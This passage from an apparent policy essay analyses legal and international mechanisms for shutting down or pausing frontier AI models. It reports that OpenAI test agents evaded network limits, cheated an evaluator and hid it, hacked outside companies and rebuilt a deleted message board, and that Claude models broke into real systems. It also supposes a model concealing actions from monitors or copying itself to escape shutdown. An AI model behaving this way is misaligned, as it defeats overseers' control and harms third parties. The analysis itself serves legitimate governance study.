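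The model's false report in the monitoring logs example looks like concealment, and the Secretary could order a shutdown without first proving that the model had a hidden goal. The company might reply that a false report caused by a bug is not concealment, but the model would already be switched off by then.

The same behaviour in a structured test would not count. The bill also covers only companies that offer the model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A literal reading would exempt new models. A model released in March 2027 would have no revenue from 2026, so the Secretary could not order its shutdown until January 2028. A court might avoid that result by counting revenue from the company's whole family of models.

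| What happens | Could the Secretary order a stop? |
|---|---|
| A model on sale hides an action from its monitors in ordinary use | Probably, if the company earned enough from it last year |
| The same model does this in a controlled test | No |
| An unreleased model does this while writing the company's software | Probably not, because the company does not offer it to anyone else |
| A model escapes from a test and attacks outside computers | Unclear |
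| A user jailbreaks a public model to find software flaws | Probably only if it leads to ten deaths or $100 million in damage |

Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the June withdrawal and to a July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by an agent that OpenAI was testing. The bill might not cover either event. Nobody accused Fable 5 of sabotage, concealment or pursuing goals of its own. The break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The government could argue that the break-in doesn't count as adversarial testing, because the bill's definition requires a controlled environment and the agent had left it.

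A good reason to exclude tests is that companies deliberately provoke bad behaviour in them, and would probably test less thoroughly if an alarming result could shut down a product. But the Secretary would then have to wait for a model to misbehave in the real world, even when a test had already shown what it was likely to do. A milder response to a bad result, such as delaying the model's release until a second team had repeated the test, would discourage testing less.

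The yearly update of the definitions might let a future Secretary include models that companies use only internally, but it would not cover the definition of an incident, so removing the exclusion for tests would take another law.

### Shutdown powers elsewhere

Two American proposals from November 2026 would let governments stop AI systems without waiting for an incident. California's recommendations include authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to limit how far AI systems can improve themselves. The SAFE AI Act, which three members of Congress outlined a day later, would let the government stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a guide for companies, objects that the summaries of these proposals do not specify what evidence would justify using these powers.

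That vagueness would help an official who had only a worrying test result, since neither summary rules out a shutdown on that basis. It would also help an official who wanted to shut down a model for bad reasons. Another advantage of California's plan over the Kill Switch bill is that it calls for independent testing during training and development as well as after release, so officials might learn about a problem before the public could use the model.

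Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can demand safety measures before an accident happens if an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for enforcing these rules.

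The EU's member governments do not vote on each recall, so none has a veto. A company can sue, but the Commission's decision stays in force unless the judges suspend it. The power's main weakness is that the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model enters the market, and that a European recall would not stop engineers in California from using the model.

Britain's general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, sets an expiry date, which the Kill Switch bill does not. Ministers can make emergency regulations under the Act if an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare has happened or is about to happen. A few strange logs from an AI model probably would not meet that test. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. If the Act applied to an AI model,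 the government could shut the model down quickly but would need Parliament's consent to keep it off.

| Power | What triggers it | Who decides | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident outside testing | Secretary of Homeland Security | In a House committee |
| SAFE AI Act | Serious and immediate danger | Federal government | Outline |
| California's recommendations | An emergency | State government | Not yet law |
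| EU AI Act | Breach of the rules or serious concern about systemic risk | European Commission | Law |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | An actual or imminent emergency | Ministers, then Parliament | Law, but not written for AI |

### Passing a shutdown law

Congress could let one official stop a model, but many people would have to agree to create that power. The Kill Switch bill has to pass the House Homeland Security Committee, the full House and the Senate, and then the president has to sign it. In the Senate, opponents can usually block a bill unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. Overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which in a full Senate would make the 67th most favourable senator decisive instead of the 60th.

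Lieu wanted the bill passed before the old Congress ended. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and he will hold their fourth-ranking post in the House. But before the elections Trump threatened to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, as Giella (2026) recalls in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. Some Republican support may not be enough either. In September the Senate blocked Republican senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to include a way for people to shut down their systems.

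Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters favoured requiring a shutdown capability, so public support does not seem to be the obstacle. But the president has to compare the bill with the powers he already uses. In June his administration used export controls to take two models offline without having to show that any incident had occurred. A law with definite triggers might make it harder to justify doing so again, so a president who valued this freedom could reasonably prefer no law.

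Using those older powers is legally risky, however. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that agencies will need new legislation to license AI models, partly because of the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic or political importance. An official who relies on an old law can act sooner but is more likely to lose in court.

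Congress is also divided over state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on AI oversight, would originally have barred states from adding their own obligations on matters such as audits and incident reporting. A revised version would let states keep stronger rules, according to a summary published in November. Lieu says he would reject a bill that prevented states from going beyond federal standards. The outcome could decide whether a second body can order a shutdown. If California had its own shutdown power and federal law did not override it, the state could halt a model that the Secretary had decided to leave running.

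### How quickly a court can act

A court can suspend an order while it considers the case (a stay) or forbid officials to carry it out (an injunction). The Kill Switch bill does not prevent the D.C. Circuit from granting a stay. Judges normally consider who is likely to win, how much each side would suffer in the meantime and what would serve the public.

Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon give some idea of how long a court challenge takes. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws. According to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), the company therefore had to challenge the designations in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

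| | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| First ruling | 26 March: blocks the government's actions | 8 April: refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: largely for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government, by two votes to one |

If Anthropic had challenged the June withdrawal on the day it happened and won an injunction as quickly as it did in California, the injunction would have come on 29 June, one day before the government lifted the last controls anyway. The D.C. Circuit, which would hear cases under the Kill Switch bill, took 28 days to rule on Anthropic's emergency motion and 200 days to decide the whole case. The hypothetical company would lose $80 million waiting for the first ruling and about $570 million waiting for the second.

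Such a company might give in long before it won its case. For the same reason, a court that refused a stay could leave a model off for most of a year without ruling that the shutdown was lawful.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic refused to drop two limits from its Pentagon contract, on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The same day, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work, which threatened its business outside government too. The formal designations followed within days. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael accused the company of seeking an "operational veto" and warned that it might disable its models during military operations.

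The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records as undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The company also had no technical means of enforcing the two limits in its contract. It could refuse to change the contract, but it had no effective authority over what the Pentagon did with the model.

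This exposes a gap in the Kill Switch bill. The Secretary of Homeland Security could give orders only to covered companies, and an order to Anthropic would not stop copies that Anthropic cannot reach. The Pentagon would have to switch off its own copies, which it controls just as the allied government in the earlier example controls the copy in its tax office.

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She found the security explanation hard to believe. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would treat Anthropic as essential to national security, and the day after it, Michael told the company they were "very close" to a deal. She also found that Hegseth had not considered milder measures as fully as the law required.

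Lin held that officials should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before they acted. Unless there is real urgency, they must tell a company what they plan to do, disclose the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing. Anthropic could then have explained that it had no remote access to the Pentagon's copies.

A misalignment warning could be urgent enough to justify ordering a shutdown before the company can respond. One of Lin's examples of urgency is a suspected terrorist group that might move its money if the government warned it of a freeze. A misaligned model with access to its developer's email might likewise learn of a planned shutdown and copy itself elsewhere. But if the logs behind the warning were six weeks old and the model had done nothing suspicious since, officials would find it harder to explain why they could not give the company two days to reply.

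The D.C. Circuit was much more willing to trust the Pentagon. Its majority found "ample support" for the view that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, also stressed that the model was unpredictable.

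Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same fact. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so she saw no technical reason to single out Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's approach would be more useful to an official with ambiguous logs, because the official could argue that nobody can rule out a hidden goal. But that argument applies to every frontier model, so it would do little to help judges tell a justified shutdown from an arbitrary one. The technology industry association CCIA objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

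The two decisions are compatible, since Lin had always left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but the government may not enforce the wider boycott. In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November.

Neither case closely matches a shutdown order. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing what the government buys, whereas a shutdown would also stop everyone else from using the model. When the court refused a stay in April, it weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interfering with the military during a war. Shutting down a public model could also harm hospitals, banks and millions of other users, which would strengthen the case for a stay.

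As a middle option, courts can find that officials broke the rules but leave the decision in force while the officials correct it. Lin notes that the D.C. Circuit did this in August 2026 in the case of Hesai, which the government had labelled a Chinese military company. This would be sensible if officials had explained a shutdown badly but the model might still be dangerous.

### Licences and free speech

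In the United States, a law that required a licence before a model's release would raise a First Amendment problem. Courts are suspicious of prior restraints, which prevent people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text that people create with the model, but not the weights. The law is unsettled. A district court treated software as speech in a 1990s case about an encryption program, but the case never produced a binding precedent.

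Mark and Scher expect courts to accept licensing for AI releases if the process has proper safeguards. They think a ban on publishing dangerous AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A misalignment warning that experts still dispute might not meet that standard.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors either to approve a film or to go to court within a short, fixed period. If judges applied these safeguards to AI, a regulator could not keep a model off the market by failing to answer. It would have to approve the model or take the company to court, where judges would have the final say. A shutdown order should be easier to defend than a block on release, since it responds to something the model has already done.

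Officials could also use a shutdown power to punish critics. Lin had unusually clear evidence of motive because Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's politics and "arrogance" in public posts. A judge would have less evidence against a more discreet official. Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and endangers protected expression. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions could discourage open debate about catastrophic misuse. People who are afraid to discuss dangers publicly may also be slower to report signs of misalignment.

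### Do courts defer in an emergency?

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that courts and legislatures defer to the executive in emergencies, and that they should, because the executive usually knows more and can act faster and in secret. Judges who cannot tell how serious a threat is may do more harm than good by interfering.

The D.C. Circuit's rulings fit this claim well, since the court explicitly gave weight to an active military conflict. Lin's rulings fit less easily, because she blocked the government's actions within weeks, while officials still insisted that national security was at stake. One possible reply is that she was not dealing with an emergency, because the Pentagon kept using Claude and negotiating. But that reply makes the claim harder to test, because a judge must first decide whether the emergency is real, which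 may be exactly what the two sides dispute.

The judges' views may explain some of the difference. Trump appointed both judges in the D.C. Circuit majority and Joe Biden appointed Lin, as the Washington Examiner notes in *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Courts also don't always defer to the president in wartime: the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War.

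Congress has behaved partly as Posner and Vermeule would expect. It did not stop the June withdrawal, but it has not rushed to give the president new powers over AI.

Whether judges should defer to officials depends on how good the officials' decisions are. Suppose officials order 100 shutdowns, each on evidence as good as one regulator's alarm in the earlier example, which meant a 64 percent chance that the model was dangerous. A court that always defers keeps 64 dangerous models and 36 harmless ones off. A court that examines each case and is right 80 percent of the time lets about 29 harmless models and 13 dangerous ones return. Examining each case is worthwhile only if restoring a dangerous model is less than 2.25 times as bad as keeping a harmless one off.

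If officials also use shutdowns to punish critics, so that only 30 of the 100 models are dangerous, the same court would restore 56 harmless models and 6 dangerous ones. Its review is then worthwhile unless restoring a dangerous model is more than about nine times as bad as leaving a harmless one shut down. Officials who abuse the power therefore weaken the case for deferring to them when a warning is real.

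A court could also keep the model off temporarily but require the government to produce its evidence within days, in private if necessary. A quick exchange of evidence can correct a serious mistake. In the California case, Michael told the court on 17 March that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation, but he had dropped the claim by 24 March.

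## A pause that needs several companies and governments

A court can keep one company's model switched off, but it has no power over a rival abroad that is training a similar one. If a misalignment warning points to a problem in how all frontier models are built, every developer able to build one may have to stop. A joint pause works like a unanimity rule, because any capable developer can defeat it by carrying on. If five developers agree to pause and each independently has a 90 percent chance of complying, the chance that all five comply is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent.

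For a 90 percent chance that all five developers comply, each would have to be about 98 percent likely to comply. With ten developers, each 90 percent likely to comply, the chance that all of them do falls to 35 percent. A long pause is also harder to keep than a short one. If the five developers decided every three months whether to continue, each with a 90 percent chance of doing so, the chance of all five complying for a year would be only 12 percent.

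### Holdouts and veto players

A company that defeats a joint pause by carrying on is a holdout, not a veto player. Suppose four companies want to pause and a fifth refuses. If the fifth were a veto player, the other four would need its agreement to start the pause. As a holdout, it has no authority over them, so they can pause anyway, but they may decide that there is no point.

A veto comes from a rule, so a new rule, such as majority voting, can remove it. A holdout can carry on after being outvoted unless somebody can force it to stop, pay it to stop or cut off its chips. It need not have taken part in the negotiations. For example, a company founded a year after the agreement could defeat the agreement if it had enough chips and skilled staff.

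A holdout does less damage the further behind it is. If the fifth company needs eight months to catch up, the others can pause for eight months before it overtakes them. An incomplete pause can also make an accident less likely. Suppose each of the five developers independently has a 2 percent chance per month of losing control of a model. If all five continue, the chance of at least one accident in a given month is 9.6 percent. If four pause, it falls to 2 percent, unless their customers and researchers move to the fifth company and help it go faster.

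A modest loss of trust can end a pause that every company wants, because each company's decision depends on what it expects the others to do. Suppose a company values a joint pause at 10, carrying on at 4, and pausing while any rival carries on at zero. It should pause if it sees more than a 40 percent chance that all its rivals will. If it has four rivals and thinks each is 90 percent likely to pause, the chance that they all do is 66 percent, so it pauses. If it thinks each is only 75 percent likely, the chance falls to 32 percent, so it carries on.

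Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. A prisoner's dilemma would be worse, because each company does best by carrying on while the others pause. If carrying on while the others paused were worth 12 to the company in the example, it would carry on even if it trusted its rivals completely. A penalty would have to exceed 2 to deter it, or 4 if inspectors caught only half of all violations.

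Anthropic has described its position in terms closer to the first version. In June 2026 it said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Inspections might be enough for a company that meant this, but a rival that wanted to get ahead would also have to face penalties. Mengesha adds that companies resist costly safety measures unless the rules seem fair, technically justified and the same for every competitor.

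### The escape of OpenAI's test agents

Interest in a joint pause grew after an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that the company was training and testing got round the limits on their network access and exchanged messages between runs that were supposed to be separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who summarise a UN scientific panel's brief on the incident, report that OpenAI wiped the agents' message board and rebuilt the service they had been using, but that the agents built a new board within days of the tests restarting.

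Engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May, but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Axios reports that the agents had also hacked another company, Modal Labs, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI did not need anyone else's consent to pause, but its pause did not bind other developers.

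Other developers had reason to check their own models. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its tests and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems.

People disagreed about what the behaviour meant. One commentator quoted in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an online essay, thought such tests were like locking a violent drunk in a liquor store. On this view, the agents' behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do in ordinary use. Amodei took it much more seriously, warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over computers across the internet. The agents did things nobody had asked them to do, which was enough to justify a halt at OpenAI. The case for a halt everywhere depended on how likely other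 companies' models were to do the same.

### From a petition to a presidential refusal

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier," asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories.

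Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counts 1,224 signatures on the letter and reproduces a breakdown from that evening, with 546 signatories at Anthropic (about 10 percent of its staff), 350 at OpenAI (about 3 percent) and 199 at Google (about 2 percent). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was the most conspicuous absence, and a pause that included everyone else would have had a well-funded holdout from the start.

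The cautious wording helped attract signatures because people could sign without believing that a slowdown was necessary or agreeing on how bad the danger was. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) complained that it understated the risk of human extinction. Mowshowitz thought a stronger text would have lost important signatories. Both may be right, but agreement to prepare for a pause is weak evidence that the same people would agree to start one. An open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training and drew tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused.

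Amodei went further on 12 September, calling for the industry to improve its models more slowly without halting training altogether. He proposed three steps.

| Step | Who must agree | Who could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each company | That company | That company |
| Developers in democracies set common limits | The companies, with government support for some kinds of coordination | Any capable developer that carries on, or a court |
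| Democratic and authoritarian governments coordinate | The governments involved | Any country with a capable developer that carries on |

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, supported the direction but thought the details needed work. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that each company can slow only itself. They add that investors have committed enormous sums on the assumption of rapid progress, and cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months.

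President Trump rejected the call the next day. According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, he accepted that there could be guardrails but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces." He wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins." House Speaker Mike Johnson also worried about China but wanted to call a meeting of industry leaders.

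Trump could not stop companies from slowing down individually, but he was a veto player on joint action. He could refuse to sign a law protecting a joint slowdown from lawsuits, and America could not join an international pause while he opposed it.

Later that month the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports. The channel could help one government warn the other about an escaped model, but it would not give either government power over the other's companies.

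### Is a joint pause legal?

An agreement between companies to stop developing and releasing products looks much like a cartel. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat some agreements as illegal per se, without considering any justification. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a joint pause could be illegal per se because competitors would be agreeing to limit what they produce.

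The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe four versions of a scheme in which a failed safety test leads to a pause. The last column gives Felstead's view of that risk.

| Version | Why developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
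| Joint agreement | They have promised one another to pause under certain conditions | High |
| Shared auditor | A model fails tests run by an auditor with whom each has a contract | Lower, but one company's failure still limits another's output |
| Legal requirement | The law obliges them to test and to pause | Mostly removed |

Promises, inspections and penalties would help companies trust a pause, but they would also expose those companies to antitrust claims by helping to prove that an agreement exists. Sharing an auditor also means that one failed test can stop several companies. If five developers each submit a harmless model, and each model has an independent 5 percent chance of failing by mistake, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one will fail.

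Showing that a pause improves safety might not be enough to defend it in court, even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI companies trying to prevent a catastrophe, but the companies' lawyers could not count on it.

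On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow down. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The consumers treat this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

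The public record shows support for a slower pace and some joint work, but not that the companies agreed on particular limits. Even so, the consumers want an injunction and triple damages. If a jury found that a slowdown had cost customers $2 billion, the companies could owe $6 billion. One judge could also use an injunction to end a pause that several companies had spent months negotiating.

The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's response that the companies wanted protection from competition. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports similar doubts from Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

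This suspicion is reasonable. If five companies each skipped a training run that would have cost $2 billion, together they would save $10 billion without losing any customers to one another. They would benefit from this even if the runs had been safe. An exemption limited to pauses that follow a failed independent test would be much harder to abuse than one covering any agreement to slow down.

Some joint work may not need an antitrust exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law allows more coordination than the companies fear. But an earlier Lawfare article notes that collaboration may be riskier when it involves access to rivals' unreleased models and private research. A joint investigation of a misalignment warning might need that access. Whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection was still an open question in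 mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors about it.

New guidance from federal agencies would help but would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Felstead prefers a law requiring developers to stop when their models pass certain thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Such a law would also bind an American company that did not want to stop. But the president and both chambers of Congress would normally have to agree to it.

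### What allies can refuse

Allied governments had no say in the June 2026 US order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Australian security agencies had received access to a preview of Mythos two weeks earlier. When the United States lifted its controls, Australians could use Fable again, but Information Age, an Australian technology news site, reported in early July that the agencies had not regained access to Mythos. Anthropic was still discussing access for foreign partners with the US government, which did not need Australia's consent to cut off the models or to decide who got them back.

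Allies have some leverage over American developers, mainly through chips, data centres and access to their markets. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Cutting off supplies could delay the next generation of models by months or years, but it would not stop a model that was already misbehaving, because the chips a developer already owns would keep working.

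A government can act faster by ordering data centres on its territory to stop running a model, but a developer with spare computers elsewhere can move the work. A ban on sales can also take effect within days, and losing enough foreign revenue can persuade a company to stop everywhere, as the earlier example of the five-week halt showed. A ban by the European Union would cut off far more customers than one by Australia, though.

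All three measures would also hurt the country that used them. A government that blocked a model might disrupt its own hospitals, and one that withheld chips might lose its access to American AI. Allies can also use the same leverage against a pause by offering chips and electricity to a developer that wants to carry on.

### The British veto over the atomic bomb

Britain once had a formal veto over how the United States used a new technology. Under the secret Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt promised that neither country would use atomic weapons against third parties without the other's consent. They also agreed not to share information about the atomic project with third parties unless both consented.

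The veto made the default safe, because nobody would drop the bomb if either government refused or failed to answer. A similar clause for frontier AI would have to require both governments' consent to release a system, rather than to shut one down.

Britain never used its veto. Its representative gave consent on 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first atomic test, and the United States bombed Hiroshima a month later. Churchill wanted the same outcome as the Americans, so Britain was an absorbed veto player. A refusal probably would not have stopped the United States, which had built the bombs and controlled them.

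The veto did not last long after the war. Congress restricted the sharing of atomic information in 1946, when most of its members did not know about the Quebec Agreement. Leading senators were dismayed to learn of it the next year, and in January 1948 Britain gave up its right of consent as part of a new arrangement on uranium and technical information. Britain's scientists and access to uranium had made it a valuable partner, but the Americans needed its help less once they could make bombs themselves. An ally that wanted a lasting veto over an AI model would be wise to have Congress approve it openly, and to keep control of something the developer could not easily replace.

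### Chips that need several signatures

Technology can help to physically enforce an ally's veto. When American Thor missiles were based in England from 1959 to 1963, a British officer and an American officer each had to use a key to launch one. AI chips could work in a similar way. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that would run only with a valid licence. An AI system would lose the computing power it needed if the licence lapsed.

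If one government issued all the licences, it would have the power to stop every such chip in the world. Several governments could share that power by splitting the digital key that signs the licences. Cryptographers can divide a key so that, for example, any three of five holders can sign together but two cannot.

Suppose five governments hold parts of the key and judge models as accurately as the five reviewers in the earlier example. If renewing a licence takes all five signatures, one refusal stops the chips, and the governments would halt almost a quarter of harmless models at the first renewal. If renewal takes three signatures, stopping the chips takes three refusals, which makes false alarms rare but lets more dangerous models through. Frequent renewals would make the five-signature rule almost unworkable. If the governments judged each model afresh every week, they would have about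 a 90 percent chance of halting a harmless model within nine weeks.

The chips would also have to resist tampering by people with physical access, and existing security features are not strong enough. Older chips without the lock would keep running. The think tank recognises that countries would have to coordinate to put the lock in every cutting-edge chip. This brings back the holdout problem, because a country that makes its own chips could leave the lock out.

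Refusing a licence that covered a whole data centre would also shut down harmless models on the same chips. Governments might refuse one for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a trade dispute. Separate licences for large training runs would be less disruptive, but the chips would have to identify what they were running without revealing commercial secrets.

### Who would decide under a treaty?

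An agreement also has to settle what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides, as Anthropic acknowledged in its June essay. The plan in *AI 2040* leaves bans to a weighted majority of countries. Under a draft agreement that MIRI researchers published in November 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would instead limit the computing power used in training and track chips to check compliance. The advantage of a fixed limit is that it applies even if governments disagree about what a few strange logs mean.

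Older treaties show how much the voting rule can matter. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request an inspection of another at short notice, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote to block it within 12 hours. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an on-site inspection would need at least 30 votes in favour from a 51-member council. If 20 members of either council wanted an inspection and the rest abstained, it would go ahead under the chemical weapons treaty but not under the test ban. An AI treaty could likewise allow an inspection or a short pause unless most members objected.

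The test ban also shows what happens when a treaty gives possible holdouts a veto. It cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and it is still not in force three decades after it opened for signature. Even if each of the 44 had an independent 95 percent chance of ratifying, the chance of all doing so would be only about 10 percent. The rule was meant to prevent some countries from giving up testing while others continued, but until all 44 ratify, no country is bound by the treaty's full obligations. An AI agreement could start with the few countries that have frontier developers and add others as they became able to build frontier models.

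A pause also needs a rule for ending it. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, by antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs, argues that politics would make it virtually impossible to restart development. A developer that expected this would have a strong reason not to stop. A pause that expired after six months unless a majority renewed it would be easier to accept than one that lasted until everyone agreed to end it.

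### Whose cooperation is essential?

Some people think AI companies should have no part in these decisions. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a plan is worthless if it fails when Altman or another chief executive refuses. Even a willing executive would not be enough, it argues, because the company might replace them or a competitor would carry on. It recommends that policymakers instead consult experts on chips, data centres and monitoring. The website also calls AI executives untrustworthy, but its main argument doesn't depend on that, since even an honest executive has a financial interest in the result.

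The June withdrawal is evidence that a government can stop a company without its consent, but the government still needed Anthropic to disable the models and develop a fix. A government would need even more help from a company to respond to signs of misalignment, because the first signs may be visible only inside the company, as they were at OpenAI in May.

A pause can require a company's cooperation even if it doesn't require its consent. The law can make the company keep its logs, admit inspectors and obey a shutdown order, with penalties if it refuses. But a resentful company might still do the minimum and leave investigators to work out the rest. That is a good reason to let companies argue about how to carry out a pause, and to put outside evaluators in their offices before a crisis, but not to let them decide whether to pause.

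No American law can compel a Chinese developer to stop. Anthropic has argued that stricter controls on chips, and on attempts to copy American models, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. American developers could use that lead to slow down without China's agreement. With a 12-month lead, they could stop for 12 months, or work at half speed for 24, before a rival working at its usual speed caught up. Either way, they would delay their own progress by 12 months.

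Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. A 12-month lead would allow a one-year pause, but only if nobody stole or copied the paused models, and the pause would use up the whole lead. A longer pause would need China to stop too. Antra doubts that any ban on training new models could last more than three or four years without somebody defecting, because secret AI is useful in a way that secret nuclear weapons are not. That is a guess from an informal conversation, but even if it is right, a ban could last long enough for the pause Amodei wants.

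Rivals may be able to verify each other's compliance. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Agreeing on terms may be harder. Anthropic believes that a larger American lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety, and it would also give American developers more time to negotiate. But if China paused while it was two years behind, it would be agreeing to stay that far behind. It would probably want something in return, most obviously the advanced chips that Anthropic wants to keep from it.
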